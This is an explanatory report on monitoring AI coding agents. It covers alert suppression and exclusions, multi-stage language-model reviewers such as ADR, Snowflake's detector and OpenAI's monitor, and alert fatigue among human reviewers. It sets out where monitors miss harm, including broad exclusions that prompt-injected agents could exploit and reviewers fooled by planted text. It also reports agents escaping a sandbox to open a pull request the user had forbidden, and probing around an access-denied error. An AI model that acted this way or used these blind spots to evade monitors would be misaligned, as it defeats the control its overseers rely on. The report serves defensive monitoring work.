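A suppression key also depends on the events containing its fields. According to Elastic's *Suppress detection alerts*, an administrator can either group all events that lack a field, as if they shared a value, or produce a separate alert for each. Kernel records often lack the agent's session, and under the first option a key of rule, host and session groups those records by rule and host alone.

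### Precision gained and recall lost

Now suppose a team adds exclusions that remove 60% of the credentials rule's false alerts and 10% of its correct ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | 100 | 40 |
| Correct alerts a day | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Harmful sessions missed in a year | 73 | 139 |

Precision more than doubles, and the reviewers have 60 fewer false alerts to read each day. The monitor also misses 66 more harmful sessions a year.

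The exclusions remove about 333 false alerts for every additional harmful session that the monitor misses. If a false alert takes four minutes to dismiss, the exclusions save reviewers about 22 hours of work per missed session. Most teams would probably accept this if the harm were a few misplaced files, but few would if it were the theft of a customer database. The calculation leaves out any additional harm that reviewers catch because they have fewer alerts to read.

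The team can easily count the hours it saves, but the 66 sessions produce no alerts, so it may never learn about them.

### Suppressing before or after correlation

Suppressing an alert before correlation weakens a correlation rule in the same way that losing an event does. If the rule needs *k* alerts and each one independently gets through suppression with probability *s*, all of them get through with probability *s*^*k*. For *s* = 0.9, that is 73% for three alerts and 59% for five.

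Real exclusions seldom remove alerts independently. An exclusion that names a program removes every alert about that program, so it hides the whole chain when that program carries out every step. If three alerts each have a 90% chance of getting past the exclusions, the chance that all three do is between 70% and 90%, depending on how the losses overlap.

GuardDuty applies suppression rules before it correlates alerts. AWS gives the example of a customer that suppresses all alerts about its container clusters. GuardDuty can then no longer use those alerts to detect an attacker who breaks into a container, steals access tokens and reaches sensitive data.

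AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection* explains that the correlation also uses "weak signals", events that do not look like a clear threat on their own. So an event too minor for an alert can contribute to a detected attack, even though a suppressed alert cannot.

A team can instead send every alert to the correlation rules and suppress only what goes to the reviewer. Suppose the team has the exclusions from the last example and the rule for a credentials read followed by an outside connection. The reviewer receives a session if its credentials alert is not excluded or if the session matches the rule.

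| Order | False alerts a day | Correct alerts a day | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 100 | 1.8 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Before correlation | 40 | 1.62 | 81% | 3.9% |
| After correlation, connection follows 5% of harmless reads | 43 | 1.78 | 89% | 4.0% |
| After correlation, connection follows half of harmless reads | 70 | 1.78 | 89% | 2.5% |

Suppressing after correlation recovers nearly all of the lost recall. This adds only three false alerts a day in the third row but 30 in the last row, half the number the exclusions removed. These results assume that outside connections follow hidden reads as often as visible ones. An exclusion for `aws` would break that assumption, because `aws` normally contacts the cloud right after it reads the keys. The sequence rule would then need its own exemption for the company's cloud account.

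Exact duplicates are the best candidates for early removal. In some container clusters, GuardDuty records each DNS lookup twice, once from the container that made it and once from the cluster's own DNS server. Dropping the second record loses little and prevents one action from being counted twice. But merging repeated alerts too early can stop a rule that counts events from working. If a monitor combines 20 credential reads into one alert without the count, those reads won't trigger a rule that requires 20.

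### Alerts that reviewers always dismiss

Teams usually justify an exclusion by noting that reviewers have dismissed the same alert every time. Suppose an agent's builds read a `.env` file through `node`, a program that runs JavaScript, and reviewers have dismissed all 40 alerts about it. Anyone who excludes these reads to save reviewers' time assumes that the 40 dismissals were right, that future reads will resemble past ones, and that the exclusion will cover only such reads.

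Reviewers who have dismissed 30 identical alerts will probably check the next one less carefully, so 40 dismissals may reflect far fewer real investigations. Even 40 correct dismissals are weak evidence that the alerts are safe to suppress. If 1.8% of these alerts flagged harmful actions, the same rate as for the rule's alerts overall, a run of 40 would still have a 48% chance of containing no harmful action. It would take about 165 correct dismissals in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

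*Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026) summarises Intezer's analysis of more than 25 million alerts from its customers. Nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts of low or informational severity, which teams tend to ignore. Of such alerts on laptops, servers and similar machines, 1.9% were real incidents. Schonberg is a marketing manager at Intezer, and the company's own product investigated the alerts.

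Schonberg concludes that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year leaves about 50 real threats uninvestigated. The percentages alone don't support this, since 1% of 450,000 is 4,500. Fifty would be 1% of 5,000 confirmed incidents a year, but the article gives no such number.

The product's accuracy, which The Hacker News puts at 98%, raises a more serious doubt. If the product wrongly judged 2% of harmless alerts to be real incidents, it would find a 2% incident rate even in a collection with no incidents, slightly more than the 1.9% that Intezer found. Some ignored alerts surely point to real incidents, but Intezer's figures are weak evidence of how many.

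A nightly backup's past reads are a fair guide to its future ones because it does much the same thing every night. Past reads are a poorer guide for a coding agent because its tasks and its model both change, which also makes baseline rules unreliable.

Reviewers dismissed only reads of one file during one build, but an exclusion for `node` covers every JavaScript program that the agent writes or downloads, including the install script of a malicious package. An exclusion for the agent's own program would be broader still, because it would cover every task the agent does.

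Prompt injection makes such broad exclusions especially risky. An attacker who breaks into a machine in the usual way may have to disguise malware as an excluded program, but one who misleads an agent can use the excluded program itself. Suppression is much easier to justify when the exclusion covers only one unchanged script that reads one file.

### How exclusions accumulate

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and U, 2026) studies what happens to exclusions after people add them to detection rules in SigmaHQ, a single public repository with contributors from many organisations. Each rule checks one event at a time, so a change to its text shows exactly what it stops matching. The study covers 8,234 revisions over about nine years to the 2,355 rules whose detection logic changed at least once.

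A program compared each version of a rule with the next. It recorded a new exclusion if the number of conditions that exclude events rose, or if that number stayed the same but those conditions listed more values. It did not record one if the number of conditions that select events also rose. This leaves out revisions that extend a rule to new events and add an exception to make the extension usable.

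Counting the values in each rule's lists was important because 31% of all new exclusions were additions to existing lists, which do not change a rule's structure. In one revision, a maintainer added `taskhostw.exe` to the list of permitted programs in a rule about password theft from Windows memory, and the rule stopped producing alerts about that program.

Maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the repository does not explain this pattern.

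Most exclusions also lasted. Dhananjeyan and U estimate that 89.9% were still in force after one year and 86.7% after three. Their method treats exclusions still in force at the end of the study as having lasted at least until then. Earlier research on the same repository found that maintainers typically reversed a change within about five days, but it included only the changes they reversed.

One rule in the study alerts when a program loads a Windows library for managing backup copies. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting files. Maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule, and 24 remain. They replaced the other three with different spellings. One exclusion covers every program in the `Program Files` folder, and a comment tells users to replace it with the exact programs they use. The exclusion had not changed in three and a half years.

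Dhananjeyan and U suggest that exclusions last because they suppress the alerts that would lead someone to reconsider them. They say this explanation fits the data, and it does, since 76% of removals happened within a year. However, a long-lasting exclusion is not necessarily bad, because a correct exclusion should stay while the software is still in use.

The study also found no sign that maintainers removed exclusions sooner when a rule was the only one covering an attack technique. This result is weak because only 71 exclusions belonged to such rules, and maintainers had removed eight of them.

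The main counts are less exact than they look. One of the researchers checked 120 revisions by hand and could not classify 27 of them. Among the rest, 83% of the revisions that the program had counted as new exclusions were new exclusions. Dhananjeyan and U call the ratio of 5.4 to 1 a minimum because their program misses some kinds of narrowing. But if only 83% of the 1,642 additions are real, the ratio falls to about 4.5 to 1, assuming the program counted removals correctly.

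They also call 86.7% a lower bound, but the actual share after three years could be lower. Their test treats an exclusion as removed only when the rule's exclusion counts return to their earlier levels. If a rule gains exclusion A, then B, and later loses A, the test can still count A as present. Neither problem changes the overall pattern, since additions would still greatly outnumber removals.

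The study is about public rules and does not show how many attacks the exclusions hid. Companies that use SigmaHQ's rules may remove some exclusions and add many of their own.

### Making exclusions safer

A narrow exclusion for the `.env` alerts might look like this:

```
EXCLUDE   from "agent process reads a credentials file"
WHEN      the program is /usr/bin/node
  AND     it runs /work/shop/load-config.js
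  AND     that script's checksum matches the approved version
  AND     the path is /work/shop/.env
OWNER     shop team
REASON    the build needs the address of the test database
EXPIRES   in 90 days
```

An agent that can edit the project can also edit the script, but if the script changes, its checksum no longer matches the exclusion and the next read produces an alert. The checksum does not cover other code that the script loads, so a malicious package could still run under this exclusion. AWS recommends similarly narrow settings in GuardDuty, where a rule that suppresses alerts about a vulnerability scanner should name both the type of alert and the machines that run the scanner.

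Dhananjeyan and U propose reviewing existing exclusions by breadth and by how easily an attacker can match them. An unprivileged program could match 64.1% of the excluded file paths by choosing a suitable file name. The researchers would start with the 12.3% that are also broad, such as whole directories, and leave alone the 18.4% that name a specific file in a protected directory.

That last recommendation is too permissive for agents. It works only if an attacker has to put a program in the protected directory, which requires special privileges. If the excluded program is `/usr/bin/python3`, an agent can use it to run a malicious script.

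Dhananjeyan and U also suggest giving exclusions expiry dates, which Splunk already supports. How much this helps depends on how often people renew them. Suppose a team adds four exclusions a week and each expires after 90 days. Eventually, about 51 will be in force at any time if the team renews none, and about 257 if it renews 80%. In the second case, about 20 will come up for renewal each week, and people may start approving them without checking.

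An exclusion's owner is responsible for deciding whether it is still needed. A team is a better owner than one person, who may leave the company before the exclusion expires. The owner can decide whether to renew an exclusion much more easily if it records why it was added and links to the alerts that prompted it.

Before adding an exclusion, a team can replay recorded attacks to check that the rule still catches them, but this needs a fairly large collection. If an exclusion hides 10% of harmful sessions, a test with 20 independent recordings has a 12% chance of including none of the hidden ones, and it takes 29 recordings to bring that chance below 5%. The team should also rewrite some of the attacks to use the excluded program, since the original recordings may never have used it. Microsoft and Elastic both let users preview a rule or a suppression on past data, but the preview shows only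 how the number of alerts would change, so the team still has to check whether any of the hidden alerts came from harmful activity.

Someone should be told whenever an exclusion changes, because an agent with administrator rights could add one itself, perhaps in an honest attempt to fix a noisy alert. Elastic's rule *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* alerts on such changes in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Elastic notes that users can exempt known behaviour from this rule too, so a careless exemption for an automation account could hide the suppressions that an agent creates through that account. Requiring a person to approve each change would prevent this, as long as the agent cannot use that person's account.

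## Language models that review agent activity

A team can have a language model read the session behind each alert and dismiss the alert if the session is harmless, whereas suppression removes false alerts without anyone examining the sessions. The model can compare the agent's actions with the user's request, which system events don't include.

### What the request adds

The user's request helps a reviewer work out which events in the deployment session need an explanation. It doesn't show which of the two accounts of the session is true, because it is the same in both. The table compares this request with a narrower one.

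| Event | "Get the deployment working again" | "Find out why the deployment failed, but change nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the configuration | Expected | Expected |
| Reads the credentials | Plausible, because the deployment logs in to the cloud | Plausible, for the same reason |
| Installs a package | Plausible, if the repair needs it | Breaks the instruction |
| Edits `.bashrc` | Doubtful, because the change outlasts the repair | Breaks the instruction |
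| Connects to an outside host | Expected, if the cloud provider owns the host | Plausible, if the agent only checks the provider's status |

The agent overstepped if it was given the narrower request, even if no attacker was involved. If it was given the broader one, the reviewer still has to look up details such as who owns the host to decide whether it overstepped.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. An internal model had found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. The user had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request, a proposed change to a public code repository. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then opened the pull request. A rule might have caught the escape, but opening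 a pull request is routine for a coding agent, and this one was a violation only because of the user's instruction.

When Anthropic designed the classifier for Claude Code's auto mode, it tested whether the classifier should see the user's messages. A version that read only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic added the messages. In most of the remaining misses that the company examined, the classifier treated those messages as permitting more than they did. It recognised the danger but took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Requests to agents are often this short, so some of these errors are probably unavoidable.

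### From a cheap first pass to a person

Most systems review sessions in stages. A cheap model, or a better one given a short prompt, reads everything and flags whatever looks suspicious. A more expensive model then investigates the flagged sessions with more time and context, and a person examines those that still look suspicious.

Auto mode uses the first two of these stages to hold actions. The first answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reads the same text and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published the results after each stage.

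| Test set | Flagged by the first stage | Flagged after both |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 93.4% | 83% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 98.2% | 94.3% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false positives but also discarded about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the first stage had flagged. This improved the ratio of correct to false flags by a factor of about 19. The final miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

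These rates are per action, and a session contains many actions. If 30 harmless actions each have an independent 0.4% chance of a mistaken block, the session has an 11% chance of at least one. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another approach.

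A harmful session reaches the right response only if every stage passes it on. Let *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ be the shares of harmful sessions that the cheap pass, the investigation and the person each recognise, counting only the sessions that reach them. Then:

**overall recall = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃**

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its internal monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a person. Attacks can be lost at each stage, so if three stages each pass on 90% of the attacks they receive, only about 73% reach a person.

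### ADR at Uber

ADR, the monitor that Li and colleagues built for Uber's agents, uses all three stages. Its sensor is a small program that runs once an hour on employees' Macs and reads the files in which the coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline store their conversations. The program uses these files to reconstruct the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. It also records the installed packages and the settings of the agent's outside tools. Each run takes about 0.2 seconds. The team considered intercepting the agents' network traffic instead, but that would have required changes to the agent software and missed much of the context on the machine.

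In the tested version, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each session first and closes the clearly harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the rest and can consult the company's security policies, a library of attack techniques and the source code of the tools the agent called. For example, the code may show that a tool described as only checking a deployment also sends the keys elsewhere. Before deployment, other agents invent variants of known attacks and run them in a sandbox, and ADR adds lessons from the successful attacks to the library.

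Li and colleagues also built a benchmark, ADR-Bench, with 302 tasks that average 28.5 tool calls. Forty-two of the tasks contain attacks, which cover 17 techniques. The researchers compared ADR with three existing detectors.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
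| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ADR did best on both counts, but the comparison favours it because its developers built the benchmark and its library covers the same 17 techniques. It raised no false alarms in 260 tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1%, which would mean 115 false alerts a day in the example organisation. ADR was weakest against agents that misuse permissions they already have, catching one attack in five. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, it caught all 38 attacks but flagged 3 of the 55 harmless tasks.

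The researchers also tested ADR without its first stage. Recall rose from 67% to about 80%, so the first stage had dismissed roughly one in six of the attacks that the full investigation would have caught, even though its instructions were to forward anything doubtful. The cost per task rose from 2.4 to 3.1 cents. At 10,000 sessions a day, 2 of them harmful, the first stage would save about $70 a day and miss about 100 more harmful sessions a year.

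That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the cheap pass also saves reviewers' time. ADR raised no false alarms in 260 tasks with the pass and two without it. Two in 260 would mean about 77 false alarms a day in the example, or five hours of work at four minutes each. But the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

In ten months of use, ADR reached more than 7,200 machines. Uber's analysts judged 34% of the alerts they received to be real problems, mostly exposed credentials. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, largely from the company's security testers, and 49% were false. Precision is therefore 34%, or 51% if the correct detections of harmless activity are counted.

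A precision of 34% is high for such rare events, but most of the real problems were exposed credentials, so it is weak evidence of how well ADR detects other attacks. Evidence for those comes mainly from the benchmarks and staged attacks. In one staged attack, a malicious email created a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking tasks, and hidden text in the ticket led an agent to read local settings and send out credentials. ADR flagged the injection, the reading of the credentials and the transfer.

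### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake, a data-storage and analysis company, tested a similar detector on records of its staff's agents. The detector looks mainly for people who use agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised work. It splits long sessions into overlapping parts, sends selected findings to a separate stage for judgement and combines the results for each session. Every finding links to the original events, so a reviewer can check the evidence.

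People then reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, precision would be only 8%. Most of the authorised work resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. The model's confidence poorly predicted which sessions were harmful.

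Snowflake says that these results do not measure accuracy in production. They cover only sessions that the detector flagged, so they do not show whether it missed harm in others. A false-positive rate cannot be calculated from them without the total number of sessions. The two companies also looked for different things, and exposed credentials are comparatively easy to confirm, so their results do not show that ADR is ten times as precise.

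The confirmed cases included both blocked attempts and actions that took effect, and some came from agents that had gone beyond the request. Before the detector escalates a session, Snowflake now wants it to establish who owns the resource, who authorised the work and what the action changed.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI described the monitor for its internal coding agents in March 2026. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool outputs. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and severity, and sent suspicious cases to people. It covered all but less than 0.1% of the traffic, and most of what it missed came from custom or local set-ups.

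About 1,000 of the tens of millions of sessions produced moderate alerts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a share of between 0.001% and 0.01%. At that rate, the example organisation would receive at most one moderate alert a day. A team can easily review that many, but the low rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of the harm.

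Some alerts were useful even though the harm was limited. In one session, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. Changing the wording made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

The monitor caught every case that employees had reported, but this only partly tests its recall. Suppose there are 100 harmful sessions, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees report 10 of the obvious ones. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious sessions and 16 of the subtle ones catches every reported case, but its recall is 36%. GovAI raises the same objection. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real use. In a separate test, the monitor caught every attempt by an agent to sabotage code changes, but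 OpenAI considers that task easier than real monitoring in several ways.

The coverage figure is also easy to misread because it applies only to coding traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the security tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that part of Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

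By July 2026, OpenAI had added a monitor for agents that work for hours or days. OpenAI says the monitor follows the whole session as it develops and can pause the agent until the user has looked at the problem. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the agent had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more than before. OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity, including a command that would have ended every process the agent had permission to stop but timed out before it ran. That rating seems to reflect the outcome more than the harm the command could have done.

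Models now do most of the review at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues report that the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other models filter and summarise the flagged transcripts, and people then review about 50 a week. The filtering models could discard many correct alerts, and a review of the remaining 50 would not reveal it.

### Cost and delay

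At ADR's price of 2.4 cents per task, reviewing 10,000 sessions a day would cost $240, which is probably less than the wages of the people who read the alerts. Cost matters more at the largest AI companies. Anthropic's figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, which would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million to review at ADR's price. Charnock and colleagues note that developers therefore often run cheap monitors on everything and save the stronger ones for riskier activity. This works only if the riskier activity is identified correctly, and ADR's first stage suggests that it may not be.

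Delay is a more serious objection. ADR judges a task in under 20 seconds on average, but its sensor collects records only once an hour. Li and colleagues found that credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared, and there were too many such alerts to review by hand. Uber responded with the simple pattern rule described earlier, which can block a prompt that contains a key before the agent receives it.

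If a monitor reviews a session only after it ends, long sessions can delay the review by hours. If an agent does harm in the first hour of an eight-hour run, a review 30 minutes after the run ends comes at least seven and a half hours after the harm. Reviewing the session while it runs shortens this delay, and holding each action until it is reviewed removes it. But a monitor that holds an action can't use what the agent does next as evidence. It makes sense to hold the few actions that can't be undone, such as sending out access keys, and to review the rest afterwards.

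### Inconsistent verdicts

Unlike a rule, which gives the same result every time it receives the same event, a language model may give different results when it reviews the same session twice or after a small change to its prompt. Its results can also change when the provider updates the model.

Li and colleagues keep the model and prompt versions fixed, and rerun their benchmarks before changing either. This guards against unexpected shifts, but any particular verdict can still be wrong. Snowflake also keeps the model's raw responses and treats an empty or unreadable response as a failure to investigate. Otherwise, a session that crashed the reviewer would look the same as a harmless one.

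Having the model read a session several times can help with borderline cases. Suppose it flags a harmful session 60% of the time. If a flag from any of three independent readings triggers an alert, the chance of missing the session falls from 40% to about 6%. But if each reading also flags 1% of harmless sessions at random, and there are about 10,000 of these a day, false alerts rise from about 100 to nearly 300 a day. If the model misses an attack because it does not understand the tool involved, all three readings will probably miss it.

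### What the reviewer should read

A model reviewer reads text that an attacker or the monitored agent may have written, and that text can influence the reviewer's verdict. METR found that basic manipulation reliably fooled Anthropic's internal monitors, even when their instructions included a warning about it.

In auto mode, Anthropic limits the problem by removing the agent's explanations and tool outputs before the classifier reads the session. In the harmful version of the deployment session, the classifier would not receive the instruction hidden in the configuration file. It could still block the key transfer, because the user did not ask for it. Anthropic found that leaving the removed text in made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions.

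When one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything it orders looks authorised even if the user never asked for it. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first.

With only the narrow view, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent that cancels job 123 got the number from a search or made it up. An investigator also needs to see the hidden instruction to find out who planted it and which other agents read it. ADR and OpenAI's monitor keep the full record for such purposes. A team can base the decision to block on the narrow view and still give investigators the full record.

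More context helps when it comes from a source the agent does not control. Without access to the tools' source code, ADR's recall fell from 67% to 57%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks in that test were new to Anthropic, so the improvement was probably not limited to known cases.

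The agent's written reasoning is the hardest source to judge. It can reveal a plan before the agent acts, and OpenAI's monitor partly relies on it. But if training rewards or penalises what the reasoning says, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It found no clear evidence that this made the reasoning less useful to monitors, but it could not rule out subtler effects and expects that enough training pressure of this kind would make it less useful.

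A reviewer can allow for this by treating the agent's reasoning as better evidence of harm than of innocence. The reviewer should escalate at once if the agent in the deployment session writes that it will send the keys to an unknown server, but should still look up the server's owner if the agent writes that it belongs to the cloud provider.

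## Alert fatigue, severity and escalation

People still have to judge the alerts that remain after suppression and model review. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and accuracy among people who receive too many alerts, most of them false. It is easy to confuse with overload, in which even attentive reviewers leave some alerts unread because they don't have enough hours. It also differs from reasonable distrust, in which a reviewer has learned that a particular rule is usually wrong and spends less effort on its alerts.

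A team can often tell overload, fatigue and distrust apart from its own records. Unread alerts point to overload. If reviewers recognise a harmful session at 9:00 a.m. but dismiss a similar one at 4:00 p.m., fatigue is the more likely cause. If they rush only the alerts from one noisy rule, they probably distrust it, and extra staff or shorter shifts will not help until someone fixes the rule.

Reviewers can also distrust alerts too much. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) describes earlier experiments in which people learned that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and responded to roughly that share of alarms. If reviewers did the same with the credentials rule, which has a precision of 1.8%, they would investigate about two of its 102 alerts a day. If they chose those at random, they would find a correct one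 about once a month.

### Seventeen hours of alerts a day

At ten minutes each, 102 alerts take 17 hours. A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts can handle 36, so the example organisation needs three reviewers on duty every day.

With only two reviewers, the team handles 72 alerts a day and the queue grows by 30. After 20 days, 600 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than eight days if the reviewers take them in order. In general, when the number of alerts arriving each day (λ) exceeds the number the team can handle (μ), the queue grows by λ − μ a day. This growth does not slow, because reviewers do not work faster when the queue is longer.

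In practice, the growth stops when the team gives up on some alerts. If the two reviewers pick 72 of the 102 at random, they read 71% of the correct ones. The combined recall of monitor and reviewers then falls from 90% to 64%, even if the reviewers correctly judge every alert they read.

Having just enough reviewers still leaves long waits, because alerts come in bursts and idle time in a quiet hour can't be used in a busy one. Three reviewers can handle 108 alerts a day, slightly more than arrive. If alerts arrive at random during the reviewers' hours and review times vary widely around ten minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 54 minutes before a reviewer opens an alert. A fourth reviewer cuts the wait to about four minutes. That is fast enough to interrupt an agent that spends an afternoon copying a database, but it may be too slow to stop one from sending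 out a set of keys.

Some agents' alerts may take longer than ten minutes to review. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of an agent that checks new customers for a bank. When a monitor flags one of its decisions, the reviewer has to determine whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as skill at sorting alerts.

### What "99% false positives" measures

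In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and 4 did not.

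The number in the title comes from one interview, not from a count of alarms. A lead analyst said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives but that the team still had to look at them. One survey respondent said that 1 alert in 100 in their own work was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

The estimated 99% is the share of alerts that are false, so it corresponds to a precision of 1%, not a false-positive rate of 99%. Later papers have blurred this distinction. For example, *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the study as evidence that false-positive rates approach 99%.

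Alahmadi and colleagues also found that most of these alarms were what one analyst called "benign triggers", in which the rule matches what it was written to match, but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule detects an outdated version of Java that a company has decided to keep. This differs from a faulty match, such as a database attack alarm that went off whenever a shop sold a "drop table", which is also a database command.

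Faulty matches and benign triggers both lower precision and take up reviewers' time. A faulty match can be fixed with a better condition in the rule, but a benign trigger needs more context, such as the user's request or a list of planned changes. In one case of a benign trigger, analysts at a centre investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. The legitimate read of the cloud keys in the deployment session is also a benign trigger, so rewriting the file paths in the credentials rule would not prevent the alert.

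Wei and colleagues sort dismissed alerts by the reason for dismissal: expected behaviour, a flawed rule, bad data or too little evidence. If reviewers record one of these reasons with each dismissal, the owner of the rule that raised the alert knows what to fix.

The researchers recruited participants through senior managers, and five of the seven centres were in the UK. The interviews are good evidence of how analysts reason about alarms, but they don't show how many attacks analysts miss.

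### Formal measures of fatigue

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 119 publications and proposed three measures:

- The **uninvestigated rate** is the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision.
- The **analyst's false-positive rate** is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst labels as malicious.
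- **Decision-quality degradation** is Δ*Q*(*t*) = *Q*(0) − *Q*(*t*), where *Q*(*t*) is the analyst's accuracy after working for a time *t*.

They define alert fatigue as beginning when at least one of these measures exceeds a limit appropriate to the site. This definition counts simple overload as fatigue. For example, the organisation with two reviewers leaves 29% of alerts uninvestigated, and would do so even if both reviewers were fully attentive.

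The other two measures, false-positive rate and accuracy, can hide fatigue. A reviewer who dismisses every alert has a false-positive rate of zero. Accuracy is misleading when few alerts are correct. If 1.8% are, a reviewer who dismisses them all unread is right 98.2% of the time. The accuracy of a reviewer who scored 95% by reading carefully would therefore rise to 98.2% if they stopped reading and dismissed everything.

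A better approach is to compare how many harmful alerts the reviewer recognises early and late in a shift. Real harmful alerts are too rare for this, so a team would have to plant test cases. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 36 alerts a day would see about one real attack a year.

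### How people respond to false alarms

Layman and Roden asked 52 volunteers, mostly recruited through a university's computing courses and mailing lists, to triage 50 simulated alerts, each about an account logging in from two distant cities. Half of the alerts were false for one group, and 43 (86%) were false for the other. The researchers excluded one participant who failed an attention check.

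| Median result | 50% of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were correct | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The lower base rate of true alerts explains most of the drop in precision in the second row. If people in the first group escalated 83% of true alerts and 80% of their escalations were correct, they also escalated about 21% of false alerts. Applying these rates to 7 true and 43 false alerts gives a precision of 39%, close to what the second group achieved. So these results do not show that more false alarms made people worse at telling true alerts from false ones.

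The second group took about 37% longer per alert on average, possibly because false alerts were harder to judge. The researchers did not check this by comparing times for true and false alerts. The study was also too small and too short to rule out a loss of attention. The mean share of true alerts that participants escalated fell from 78% to 69%, which could be due to chance, and nobody worked for more than an hour.

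Research on hospital alarms provides evidence from real work. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They measured how long the nurses took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had not required action.

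| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The typical response became ten times slower in intensive care. On the ward it hardly changed, but the slowest responses took much longer. Fatigue could explain this, as Bonafide and colleagues suggest. The nurses may also have been overloaded, since the study did not adjust for their workload, or they may have made a sensible judgement after just checking the patient.

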